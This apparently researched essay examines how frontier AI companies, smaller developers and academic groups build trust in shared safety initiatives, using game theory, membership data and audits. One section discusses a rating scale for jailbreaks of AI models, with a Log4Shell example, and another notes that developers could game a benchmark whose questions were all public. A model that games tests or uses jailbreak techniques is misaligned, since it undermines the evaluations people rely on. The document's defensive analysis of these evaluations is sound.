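# Building trust between frontier AI companies, smaller developers and academic groups in shared safety initiatives

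## Who the parties are and why cooperation between them is difficult

In shared safety initiatives, separate organisations work together to make artificial intelligence (AI) less dangerous. They may test one another's models, warn each other about attacks and accidents, write common standards or pool computing power. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds more demanding forms, such as an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Two companies can do these things directly or through a coordination body, which brings separate institutions together for safety work. Examples are the Frontier Model Forum, which a handful of large US technology companies fund, and the Partnership on AI, which also includes universities, charities and broadcasters.

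Most shared safety work is voluntary, and the organisations that might do it have reasons to hold back. Some compete for the same customers. Others depend on a company's money or models while claiming the right to criticise it. An organisation will join an initiative only if it expects to gain more than it risks, and the gains and risks are different for a company with thousands of employees, a start-up with ten, and a university laboratory.

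### What each party wants and fears

A frontier company is a firm that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can supply things that no outsider can, especially its unreleased models and its records of how people try to misuse its models. In return, it can hope for early warning of an attack that has already hit a rival, and for some assurance that it will not lose the market to a less cautious firm by being careful.

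A frontier AI company's secrets are worth a great deal. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report from July 2025 that Meta hired one person away from Apple with a pay package above $200 million. Safety work involves the same kind of knowledge that makes such a person valuable, because a tester who wants to know why a safeguard failed will soon ask how the company trained the model. A joint test that delays a launch by a month also gives a competitor a month of sales.

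Legal risk also makes cooperation difficult. A written finding that a model is dangerous can surface in a lawsuit once it has been shared outside the company. Antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that harm competition, adds a risk specific to cooperation, because two rivals that agree to hold back a model until it is safe have also agreed to restrict what they sell. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from safety work even where the fear has little legal basis, and notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits. The worry is plausible, but it also gives companies a respectable reason to withhold what they would rather not share, and outsiders can seldom tell which motive is at work.

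Smaller developers are firms or open-source projects that build or host AI models without a frontier company's money, staff or computing power. They adapt models to trades and languages that the largest companies neglect, so they see failures that those companies miss. If they ignore a safety standard, a good part of the market is left uncovered. They mostly want an initiative to provide test sets, tools, and computing time they could not otherwise afford. Felstead argues for pooled computing because a small laboratory that runs short of resources is likely to cut safety work early.

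Smaller developers' scarcest resource is staff. If a new standard takes two employees' full time to follow, a firm of ten loses a fifth of its staff to it, while a company of five thousand hardly notices. The smaller firm will be even more suspicious of the standard if a larger competitor helped to draft it, because a rule that requires the same amount of work from every company favours the larger ones. It does so even if the competitor acted in good faith.

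Two events in July 2026 show how this suspicion can divide an industry. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies had signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that the letter warned of "premature restrictions" on such models, and that OpenAI had signed after all. Within days, more than 30 companies had joined an Nvidia-led security alliance, again without the same three companies, according to *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026). These events show that companies will organise separately when they think somebody else's idea of safety threatens their business. They are not good evidence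 about the firm of ten, because the best-known signatories are very large companies with their own commercial interest in open models, and Microsoft and Meta also belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

Academic groups are university researchers. They have no product to sell, which is much of their value, because a finding that a safeguard works is more credible from someone the company does not pay. But academic careers depend on publication and credit, so the confidentiality that makes a company willing to share its material can make the project worthless to the researcher. A doctoral student who spends a year on a confidential report, for example, has nothing to show for it when applying for the next job.

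Academics also lack the computing power to train large models, and they often reach a frontier model through the same paid interface as any other customer, which hides its internal workings. Because the company can close the account, a group that needs continued access has a reason to soften its criticism, and others may suspect it of doing so. Smaller costs, such as travel, also keep people out. In *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), written after its forum in Geneva, Partnership on AI admitted that gatherings on AI governance, including its own, often remain prohibitive for civil society groups and participants from poorer countries because they are mostly held in expensive cities that are hard to reach.

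Smaller developers and academic groups depend on frontier companies more than the companies depend on them. Two frontier companies can each hurt the other, so both have a reason to keep their commitments. If a company breaks its word to an academic group, however, it loses some reputation, while the group may lose its research programme.

### Trust and verification

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. A company that lends an unreleased model to a rival's testers makes itself vulnerable, since the testers might copy a technique or leak a result. So does a researcher who builds a three-year project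 on access that a company can withdraw at short notice. Cordial meetings and exchanged press releases do not involve trust in this sense, because neither organisation becomes vulnerable to the other.

Mayer and colleagues found that earlier writers had traced trust to as many as ten characteristics of the person trusted, and they reduced these to ability, integrity and benevolence. In plainer words these are competence, honesty and goodwill. (They point out that Aristotle gave much the same account of why an audience believes a speaker.)

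Competence is specific to a field. A company may train excellent models but be careless with other people's confidential files, in which case a partner can reasonably trust its test results and still refuse to send it anything sensitive. For Mayer and colleagues, honesty means that a party keeps to principles the other side finds acceptable, so that its words match its acts. Consistency alone is not enough, because a firm that pursues profit at any cost may be consistent. Goodwill is a wish to benefit the other party for reasons other than profit, and it is bound to be scarce between competitors.

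Goodwill is slow to develop. Mayer and colleagues propose that honesty matters most at the start of a relationship, when each side can learn the other's record from third parties, and that goodwill matters more as the two deal with each other directly. If that is right, a new coordination body should not rely much on goodwill among its members, but it can ask them for a record of kept promises and proof of competence in the task at hand. However, Mayer and colleagues offered these as propositions for others to test, and they were describing trust between individuals inside an organisation. Goodwill between companies may be lost when a chief executive leaves.

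Verification, unlike trust, means checking by inspection, testing or records whether a party did what it promised. Mayer and colleagues argue that people can cooperate without trust. Their example is an employee who works smoothly with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Rival companies can also cooperate this way under a contract with stiff penalties. Participants need trust only for what they cannot check, such as what a visiting tester remembers after returning a borrowed laptop.

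An initiative can therefore reduce its need for trust but not eliminate it, and predictability is a poor substitute. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is entirely predictable, as Mayer and colleagues observe, but nobody will bring that manager bad news. An AI company that reliably cuts off its critics will likewise hear about its model's failures late.

### Why careful companies may still race

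Even well-meaning companies can end up cutting corners. The standard account of this is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while they all worked at OpenAI.

Askell and colleagues point out that careful AI development is expensive, since it takes testing and research and sometimes means delaying or dropping a product. In most industries, a firm that skimps on safety later loses customers or faces lawsuits or fines. They think these pressures work less well on AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a neural network is, and regulators and developers find it hard to measure. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a very large harm could exceed what any company or insurer can pay.

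Cooperation is harder when companies are in a race where coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been had they all been careful, but their systems are more dangerous. This is a collective action problem: all the parties would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each believes it is in its own interest not to. Drug companies also gain from speed, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation and liability have prevented a race to the bottom among them by raising the minimum standard of safety.

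In this argument, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, however fiercely it competes on everything else. This distinction matters legally. A price war is also a collective action problem for the firms in it, but the public benefits when they fail to solve it, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent them from solving it. Cartels are also agreements to hold back, so companies that want to solve the collective action problem in safety have to show that the public gains from their agreement.

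Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation likelier:

- *High trust*: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: mutual cooperation is worth more.
- *Low exposure*: a company loses less if it cooperates and the others do not.
- *Low advantage*: a company gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- *Shared downside*: the outcome is worse if nobody cooperates.

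They use "trust" more narrowly than Mayer and colleagues do, to mean the probability that a company assigns to the others' cooperation. The two ideas are reasonably compatible. This probability corresponds to the expectation in Mayer and colleagues' definition, and the remaining factors determine how high it must be before a sensible company accepts the exposure.

In this invented example, two firms each choose whether to be careful or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the firm that is choosing.

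| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Firm races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. Being careful is then worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Being careful is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p is above 2/3.

Suppose each firm thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will be careful. Both firms would most like both to be careful, and neither is greedy or reckless, but they race because they are not quite sure enough of each other. Each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had been careful.

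An arrangement could limit the damage to a careful firm whose rival races, for example by letting the firm resume work as soon as it learns that the rival has not followed. If this raises the 0 to a 1, being careful is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is more than 2 + p whenever p is above 1/2. The same two firms, with the same 60 per cent confidence, now both choose to be careful, although neither trusts the other more than before.

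With these numbers, a one-point change in favour of care in any of the other payoffs would also lower the threshold to 1/2. Two-point changes have different effects. If the careful firm gets 2 even when its rival races, care never does worse than racing, whatever the value of p. Raising the reward for mutual care from 4 to 6 only lowers the threshold to 2/5. The figures are made up and prove nothing about real companies, but they suggest why the designer of an initiative might try to reduce a careful firm's loss when its rival races before promising larger shared benefits.

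The example also uses payoffs that favor cooperation. If the 3 were a 5, racing against a careful rival would be the best outcome of all. Racing would then be worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and 4p exceeds that only if p is above 2, which is impossible because a probability can't be above 1. Each firm would therefore do better by racing, however much it trusted the other. Game theorists call this version a Prisoner's Dilemma and the original a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but are tempted to chase hares alone. Reassurance can be enough to secure cooperation in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

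The main disagreement is over whether AI development is more like a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Repeated dealings help, since a firm that exploits its rival now loses that rival's cooperation later. Askell and colleagues note that this can give a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a payoff structure more like a Stag Hunt's. They also concede that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single game, because firms would have no later chance to retaliate. Someone who expects one company to pull decisively ahead within a few years therefore has less reason to trust voluntary promises than someone who expects a long contest among near equals. But a close contest also makes cooperation difficult, because a company with a rival close behind has more to gain from cutting corners.

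Askell and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their model. It treats companies as either careful or not, though real companies can be careful to varying degrees. Companies may also neglect safety without having decided to, and their rivals may be unable to tell whether they are keeping an agreement. The analysis assumes a real advantage in coming first, though latecomers in other industries have often done better. It also covers only companies. A university group is not racing to release a product, so its payoffs differ, but the idea of exposure still applies. A researcher will start the three-year project only if the loss from a broken promise is bearable.

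Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its latest model is an example of one firm being careful first. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would delay the training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means making a model behave in line with human values and intentions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion, so new shareholders would bear part of the cost of any lost ground.

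Anthropic acted like the careful firm in the example by delaying before it knew what its rivals would do, though a delay of weeks keeps its exposure small. Amodei also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, which would prevent every company from racing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. This is some reassurance, but not much, because endorsing a rule for everyone is much easier for a rival than matching a delay. An agreement among American companies also would not limit their exposure to competitors that never sign it, and Amodei ruled out stopping altogether on the ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

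### The main bodies

Four organisations account for much of the standing cooperation, and their memberships are quite different. The Partnership on AI has the broadest membership. Its *Progress Through Partnership* records that five technology companies founded it, and the partners named in its *Annual Report 2025* include the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and the Oxford Internet Institute alongside Apple and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum has the narrowest. Its *Membership* page lists only six companies, and its *Our mission* page gives its main concern as severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

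MLCommons grew out of meetings in 2018 between engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google and three American universities, according to its *Our Five Key Principles*. It took up AI safety testing only in 2023. The remaining body is a consortium that the US government runs through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and turned its work towards measurement, innovation and AI adoption, so existing members had to sign an amendment to stay in a consortium with wider aims than the one they had joined.

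| Body | Founded | Members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | More than 150 organisations in over 20 countries: companies, universities, civil society groups and media | To see that AI development benefits people and society |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (as of 2025) | To identify best practices, advance safety science and share information about severe risks from frontier AI |
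| NIST AI Consortium, formerly the AI Safety Institute Consortium | Announced 2023, founded 2024 | More than 280 organisations at its establishment | To develop ways of measuring and evaluating AI, and to promote innovation and adoption |
| MLCommons | 2020 | More than 125 members and affiliates: companies, academics and non-profits | To build open benchmarks and datasets, including tests of AI safety |

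## Choosing shared work that benefits every participant

A new coordination body has no record of kept promises, so prospective participants judge it largely by the first thing it asks of them. If it starts with an agreement to hold back dangerous models, it asks for the most trust before it has had a chance to earn it. A smaller project that works gives participants a reason to attempt a harder one. At this stage, participants need to see that they have benefited, because promises of future benefits are easy to make.

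### What makes a good first project

Participants should choose a problem they all already have. If only the largest companies have it, the others are there mainly to make the initiative look broad. Solving the problem alone should also bring little competitive advantage, since a company that could win customers with the answer will keep its best ideas to itself. The work should produce something usable within months, because budgets come up for renewal every year and AI changes so fast that a three-year project may deliver a test for models nobody uses any more.

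These conditions exclude a lot of important work. A training method that made models both safer and more useful would help everyone, but whoever found it first could sell it. Every developer would like proof that its most capable model has no hidden aims, but a new committee is unlikely to produce that soon. A scale for ranking attacks or a common set of test questions usually meets the conditions. Such projects are fairly dull, and they would not make AI much safer on their own, but they let participants learn to work together at low risk.

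### Areas of mutual interest

An unusually broad group supports the argument that rivals can gain from joint safety research. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta and researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, all contributing as individuals. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), describes "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would share widely out of self-interest.

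They reason that some safety advances give a company almost no edge over its rivals, while an accident or a successful attack damages everyone. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. They suggest joint work on areas such as risk evaluations, standards for managing risk, and thresholds for when a danger is serious enough to require action.

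The comparison with aircraft is helpful but incomplete, because a crash can make passengers nervous about flying in general, whereas a scandal at one chatbot company may send its customers to another. The argument therefore works best for harms that the public would blame on the whole industry, or for attacks that criminals could repeat against any company's model.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. The updated consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further in some respects. It states that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often does the parties little or no competitive harm, except where sensitive intellectual property is involved. It adds that there is a commercial reason to cooperate, because doubts about safety are holding back the adoption of AI.

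That reason can also give a company good cause to work alone. If customers hesitate to buy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) because they find them unreliable, the first company to make a reliable one will win those customers. A coordination body would do better to look for problems where the science is mature and the difficulty is getting everyone to use it. The 2026 consensus puts preventing AI-generated child abuse images in this category and proposes shared filters to remove such material from training data. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to apply it.

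### A common scale for jailbreaks

Rating the severity of jailbreaks is a good candidate for shared work, because every developer of a capable model faces jailbreaks and a rating scale is more useful when rivals also use it. A jailbreak is a reproducible way of making a model give what its safeguards should withhold. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical use, while others could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. A company that cannot tell them apart may spend its time on trivial ones, and two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently.

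In late 2026 the Forum published version 1.0 of a scale for jailbreaks that involve hacking. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four scoring categories:

- *Capability gain* and *capability scope*, which concern what the jailbreak unlocks.
- *Ease of deployment* and *ease of discovery*, which concern how readily an attacker could find and use it.

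The framework combines the four scores into a tiered assessment. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams already use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

Anthropic, a member of the Forum, had published a draft scale with four very similar categories in July 2026, which shows how such a score can work. An assessor first judges how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If it adds nothing, the score is zero. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores for the four categories to reach a level between 0 and 4. The assessor may then raise the level for reasons the categories don't cover, but may never lower it.

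One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model does the same thing. Ratings therefore go out of date, and a body that maintains a common scale has to keep revising old scores as well as issuing new ones.

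A scale is only useful if different people reach similar ratings with it. The Forum plans to test this on a range of jailbreaks, and also to check whether the ratings correspond to real differences in risk. Agreement is easy to overstate. Suppose two assessors each rate the same 100 jailbreaks and each calls 80 of them minor and 20 serious. They give the same rating in 80 cases, which sounds impressive. But if they had handed out those ratings at random, they would still have agreed about 68 per cent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieved:

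(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this invented case, 30 of the jailbreaks were called serious by at least one assessor, and the assessors agreed on only 10 of those.

The choice of assessors will matter as much as the statistic. A company benefits from low ratings for jailbreaks of its own model, while its competitors may benefit from high ones. A convincing test would have the affected company, a rival and an outsider rate each jailbreak separately. Five colleagues who had all worked on the scale would probably agree, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

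The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them in consultation with its members, so outsiders can propose changes, but the Forum and its members choose which to adopt. A smaller developer may well ask how much of the shared scale comes from one member's draft. Executives of five of the Forum's six members, all except Meta, praised the framework in the announcement. Praising it required very little of them, and a member changing the order in which it fixes jailbreaks because of the ratings would be better evidence of the framework's value.

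### A test with hidden questions

Developers and their customers also want to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers, and nobody should rely on a seller's rating of its own product. To meet this need, an MLCommons working group built AILuminate, a benchmark, or standard test. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe the process as open.

The safety test covers twelve categories of hazard. According to MLCommons, it has over 24,000 prompts in each language, of which 12,000 are public and 12,000 are secret. A developer can practise freely on the public prompts, but its official grade depends on the secret ones. MLCommons uses a set of AI models it tuned for the purpose to check whether each answer breaks the guidelines.

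Rivals can trust one another's grades because half of the test questions are secret. If all the questions were public, a company could train its model to handle only those questions, and every company would suspect the rest of doing so. An honest company would then have no way to show that it had earned a good grade. With half the questions secret, preparing for the test is roughly the same as making the model safer. The public half lets a developer with no connections at MLCommons see what the test requires.

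Grades are relative. MLCommons compares a model with a group of small, openly available reference models. Suppose those models give unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of the 12,000 secret prompts, or 240. The grades would then work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
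| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Under 0.1 per cent of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

A relative scale lets a company compare itself with the field without agreeing on how much danger is acceptable, which would take much longer to settle. But a "Good" rating only means that a model is about as safe as the reference models, so a buyer who assumes it is safe enough for a school may be wrong.

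Evaluators also need to keep their secret prompts secret. A commercial model normally runs on its owner's computers, so the owner could record the prompts, and the evaluator has to rely on a contract that forbids it. In August 2026 Google DeepMind began a trial with MLCommons and other partners to remove this weakness. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a sealed computing environment that hides the evaluator's prompts from Google and the inner workings of Google's model from the evaluator. The design is promising for rivals, although the trial used one of Google's lighter models and ran on Google's own cloud service.

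The safety test is at version 1.0, although MLCommons also uses the label 1.1 for the suite in English and French. A companion test of resistance to jailbreaks is still a draft at version 0.5. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports a total of 59,624 prompts, 477 images and 109 tested models for the whole family of tests.

While a test is in development, MLCommons concentrates on open-weight models and withholds their names from the results. This is sensible because a developer can help improve an unproven test without risking a bad headline. It also gives the test a chance to attract an outside audience on its merits, as AILuminate has done. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used AILuminate results to show that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades in normal use, and that all the models tested did worse under deliberate attack.

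The safety test's main limitation is that it examines one question and one answer at a time. It leaves out dangers that emerge over a long conversation, and it was not designed for agents that work through hundreds of steps. The narrow scope probably made it possible to finish a first version that competitors could accept, but a growing share of what models do falls outside it.

### An account for each participant

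A project can benefit the group as a whole and still leave some members worse off. A coordination body can check for this by drawing up a yearly account for each type of participant. It would compare the gains, such as staff time saved or an attack prevented, with the membership fee, the staff time spent and the exposure, which is the expected cost of something going wrong. If a firm estimates a 5 per cent chance each year of a leak that would cost it $3 million, its exposure is 0.05 × $3 million, or $150,000 a year.

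The following figures are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year. The academic group's exposure is mostly the harm that delayed publication does to its members' careers.

| Participant and terms | Fee | Staff | Exposure | Total cost | Gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 200 | 250 | 150 | 600 | 800 | +200 |
| Small developer, nearly the same terms | 200 | 220 | 100 | 520 | 150 | −370 |
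| Small developer, adapted terms | 10 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 150 | +70 |
| Academic group, delayed publication | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Academic group, right to publish | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80 | +30 |

The large firm has a comfortable surplus and may not understand why the small developer is reluctant. Waiving the small developer's fee would not be enough, because it would still face costs of 320 for a gain of 150. Most of the remaining cost is staff time, so the body has to ask for less of it, for example by running the tests itself or by replacing a monthly meeting with a two-page summary. The body can also reduce the developer's exposure by letting it receive warnings without handing over its own confidential records.

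Cutting the small developer's fee by 190 also shifts that cost to somebody else. If the large firm covered it, its surplus would shrink from 200 to 10, and it could not afford to do the same for a second small developer. A simpler form or a shorter meeting saves money without making another member pay more.

The academic group is close to breaking even, so a right to publish is enough to make participation worthwhile. A research grant, like those from the Forum's AI Safety Fund, would help by raising the group's gain instead. The right to publish may increase the large firm's exposure, since an embarrassing result could appear sooner, but in this example the firm would be better off leaving only if the added exposure exceeded 200.

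Real participants will find the gains harder to estimate than the costs, and they may exaggerate either to get a better deal. The gains also depend on who else takes part. If the small developer leaves, the large firm no longer hears about the failures that only the small developer sees, so its gain of 800 also falls.

### A free programme that lost two-thirds of its participants

A US government programme shows what can happen when participants get too little in return for their effort. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016. Companies and public bodies use it to exchange technical signs of cyberattacks, such as the internet address of a server that attackers control. Taking part is voluntary and free.

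The department's inspector general has audited the programme repeatedly. These figures are from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column includes defensive measures as well as signs of attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
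| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65 per cent in four years. The number of items shared collapsed and then recovered, but most of the recovery came from one private company that joined in March 2024. That year it supplied 89 per cent of the programme's public collection and 83 per cent of its federal one. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million, not far above the year before. The collapse in 2022 happened mainly because one federal partner that had shared about 9 million items stopped contributing. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that this partner had security concerns about transferring its data.

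The auditors blamed much of the fall in participation on poor recruitment. CISA stopped promoting the programme in May 2022 without explanation, pausing its recruitment efforts, and one major organisation learned of the programme only through its own research. But participation had already halved by the end of 2021, before the pause and before the large federal partner left, so neither event can explain the steepest part of the fall.

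The quality of the information is a better candidate. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reported on an audit of 2019 and 2020, when participation was still rising. The audit found that the information participants received "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". CISA officials later told the auditors that participants minded the volume less than the difficulty of finding what was relevant to their industry. Some avoided the unsorted data and used more specialised sources.

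The fall was also about 65 per cent among both federal agencies and everyone else. Federal agencies had no trade secrets to protect from competitors, and the White House had told them to take part, so commercial caution cannot fully explain the fall. Something that affected both groups, such as unhelpful data or the work of connecting to the system, fits the pattern better.

This evidence is only suggestive. CISA's records on participants were inaccurate, so some of the apparent departures may have been corrections to an old list. The participants who spoke to the auditors in 2025 said they found the programme useful. However, only 10 of the 135 that the auditors approached replied, and organisations that had left in disappointment were presumably not among them.

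### How to tell whether participants benefit

A large total, such as the 10 million items of 2024, does not show whether participants benefited. Meserole (2026), who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that exchanges of information about frontier AI should "focus on signal rather than volume". The Forum has reported some results from its own exchange. A body that follows this advice has to count what participants did with the information they received.

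Suppose a contributor sends a developer 200 warnings in a year, and the developer acts on 12 of them and changes its safeguards because of 4. The useful figures are the 12 and the 4, preferably with a note of how serious each problem was, since one important fix may justify the whole year's work. Counting fixes also makes it harder for a contributor to look generous by sending a lot of material nobody needs.

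Time saved is also worth recording, although estimating it involves some guesswork. If the first company to notice an attack took three weeks to understand it, and a second company stopped the same attack two days after the warning, the second probably saved a couple of weeks. An academic group might count the months it would have spent building its own test set.

Renewals show whether participants think the whole arrangement is worth what they put into it. The body should count them separately for large firms, small developers and academic groups, because the total can stay high even when an entire group leaves. Renewals are most informative when staying requires money or effort. An organisation can remain on the list of a free service for years after its staff have stopped looking at the data, so the count of 105 participants in Automated Indicator Sharing may overstate interest in it.

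Several warning signs can appear before anyone leaves. Participants may start getting the same information elsewhere. Security Magazine reported that an early audit had found federal and private partners already turning to other systems for good data. Participants may also stop answering surveys, or send a junior colleague to meetings that a head of security used to attend. Relying heavily on one contributor is a danger even when total contributions are rising. It is also a danger if a body cannot account for its own spending, a problem the auditors also found at CISA.

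A body that sees these signs should first ask participants who have left or become inactive what taking part required of them and what they got for it. Recruiting new members before improving the service would only disappoint more people. It also helps to agree at the start on a date by which a project must show results or close, because the staff running a project are rarely the first to notice that nobody uses it.

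## Deciding who may join and who governs

A shared project needs a way to decide who takes part, who pays and who makes the final decision when participants disagree. These choices are hard to reverse, because the founding members usually write the rules for admitting everyone else. They also affect who will believe the results. Companies speak more freely in a small group of their peers, but outsiders then have to guess what the group agreed and why.

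Coordination bodies for AI safety have included a club of large companies, an organisation whose board companies share with outsiders, and a consortium open to almost any organisation. Each has gained the trust of some participants and lost the trust of others.

### A club of six companies

The Frontier Model Forum limits membership to companies that meet its stated criteria. A company must provide evidence that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must also have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a launch, and support outside research and evaluations. Finally, it must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

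The three-year commitment is sensible because it stops a company from joining for the publicity and leaving at the first difficult request. It also gives the other members some assurance that their effort will not be wasted.

A company can meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement without having the best current model. For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the leading company releases a model in January, a firm that matches it in October still meets the requirement, provided its model outperforms everything from the year before. Several companies outside the Forum could plausibly qualify. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot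 AI as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's membership has not grown for more than two years. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the news list on the Forum's *Publications* page shows no new member since. The Forum does not say whether anyone else has applied, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has rejected applicants or had none.

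Each member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a board of six company employees, at least four of whom worked in policy or public affairs. People in those jobs can make commitments for their companies, which is useful, but they also look after their companies' reputations.

The same annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. Fees from its six members fund the Forum, so the 2025 figure averages $500,000 per member. This average is not a published fee, and the Forum may charge some members more than others. It is a small sum for these companies. Meta reportedly gave one recruit a pay package above $200 million in 2025, more than sixty times the Forum's revenue for that year. For a firm of ten people, $500,000 could be several salaries, and in the previous section's hypothetical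 example of costs and benefits, even a $200,000 fee was far too much for a small developer.

The Frontier Model Forum once planned to give outsiders a formal role. Its 2023 launch text, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide strategy and priorities. In September 2024 the Forum was still planning the board, which it described as a global body that would include leaders from academia and civil society. Two years later, the Forum's account of its governance no longer mentioned an advisory board. The Forum does consult outsiders, for example by inviting external biosafety experts to working group meetings every two months, but these experts have no say over what the Forum works on. Quietly dropping the promise probably also reduced trust in the Forum among non-members.

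### A board shared with outsiders

The founding companies of the Partnership on AI announced in 2016 that corporate and non-corporate members would have equal representation on its board. The independent directors it named in January 2017 included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, which was then a non-profit laboratory. The director from OpenAI was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and OpenAI is now one of the largest companies in the industry. A body that reserves seats for non-corporate members should therefore check every few years that the people holding them still qualify.

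Equal seats prevent either side from winning an ordinary vote alone. However, the board governs only the Partnership's own projects and publications. Each company still decides what it sells, so an outside director can win every vote without changing any product.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 for roughly this reason. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking, and that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now had also come to favour an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because its founders included companies that had developed the technology.

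The complaint is partly unfair, because the Partnership had no power to give companies orders. But companies can choose to consult people, and Access Now had joined in the hope that they would. The Partnership could have settled the argument by keeping a public record of what each company did with each recommendation. Without one, a critic who thinks the companies ignored everything and a director who thinks they listened are both relying on impressions.

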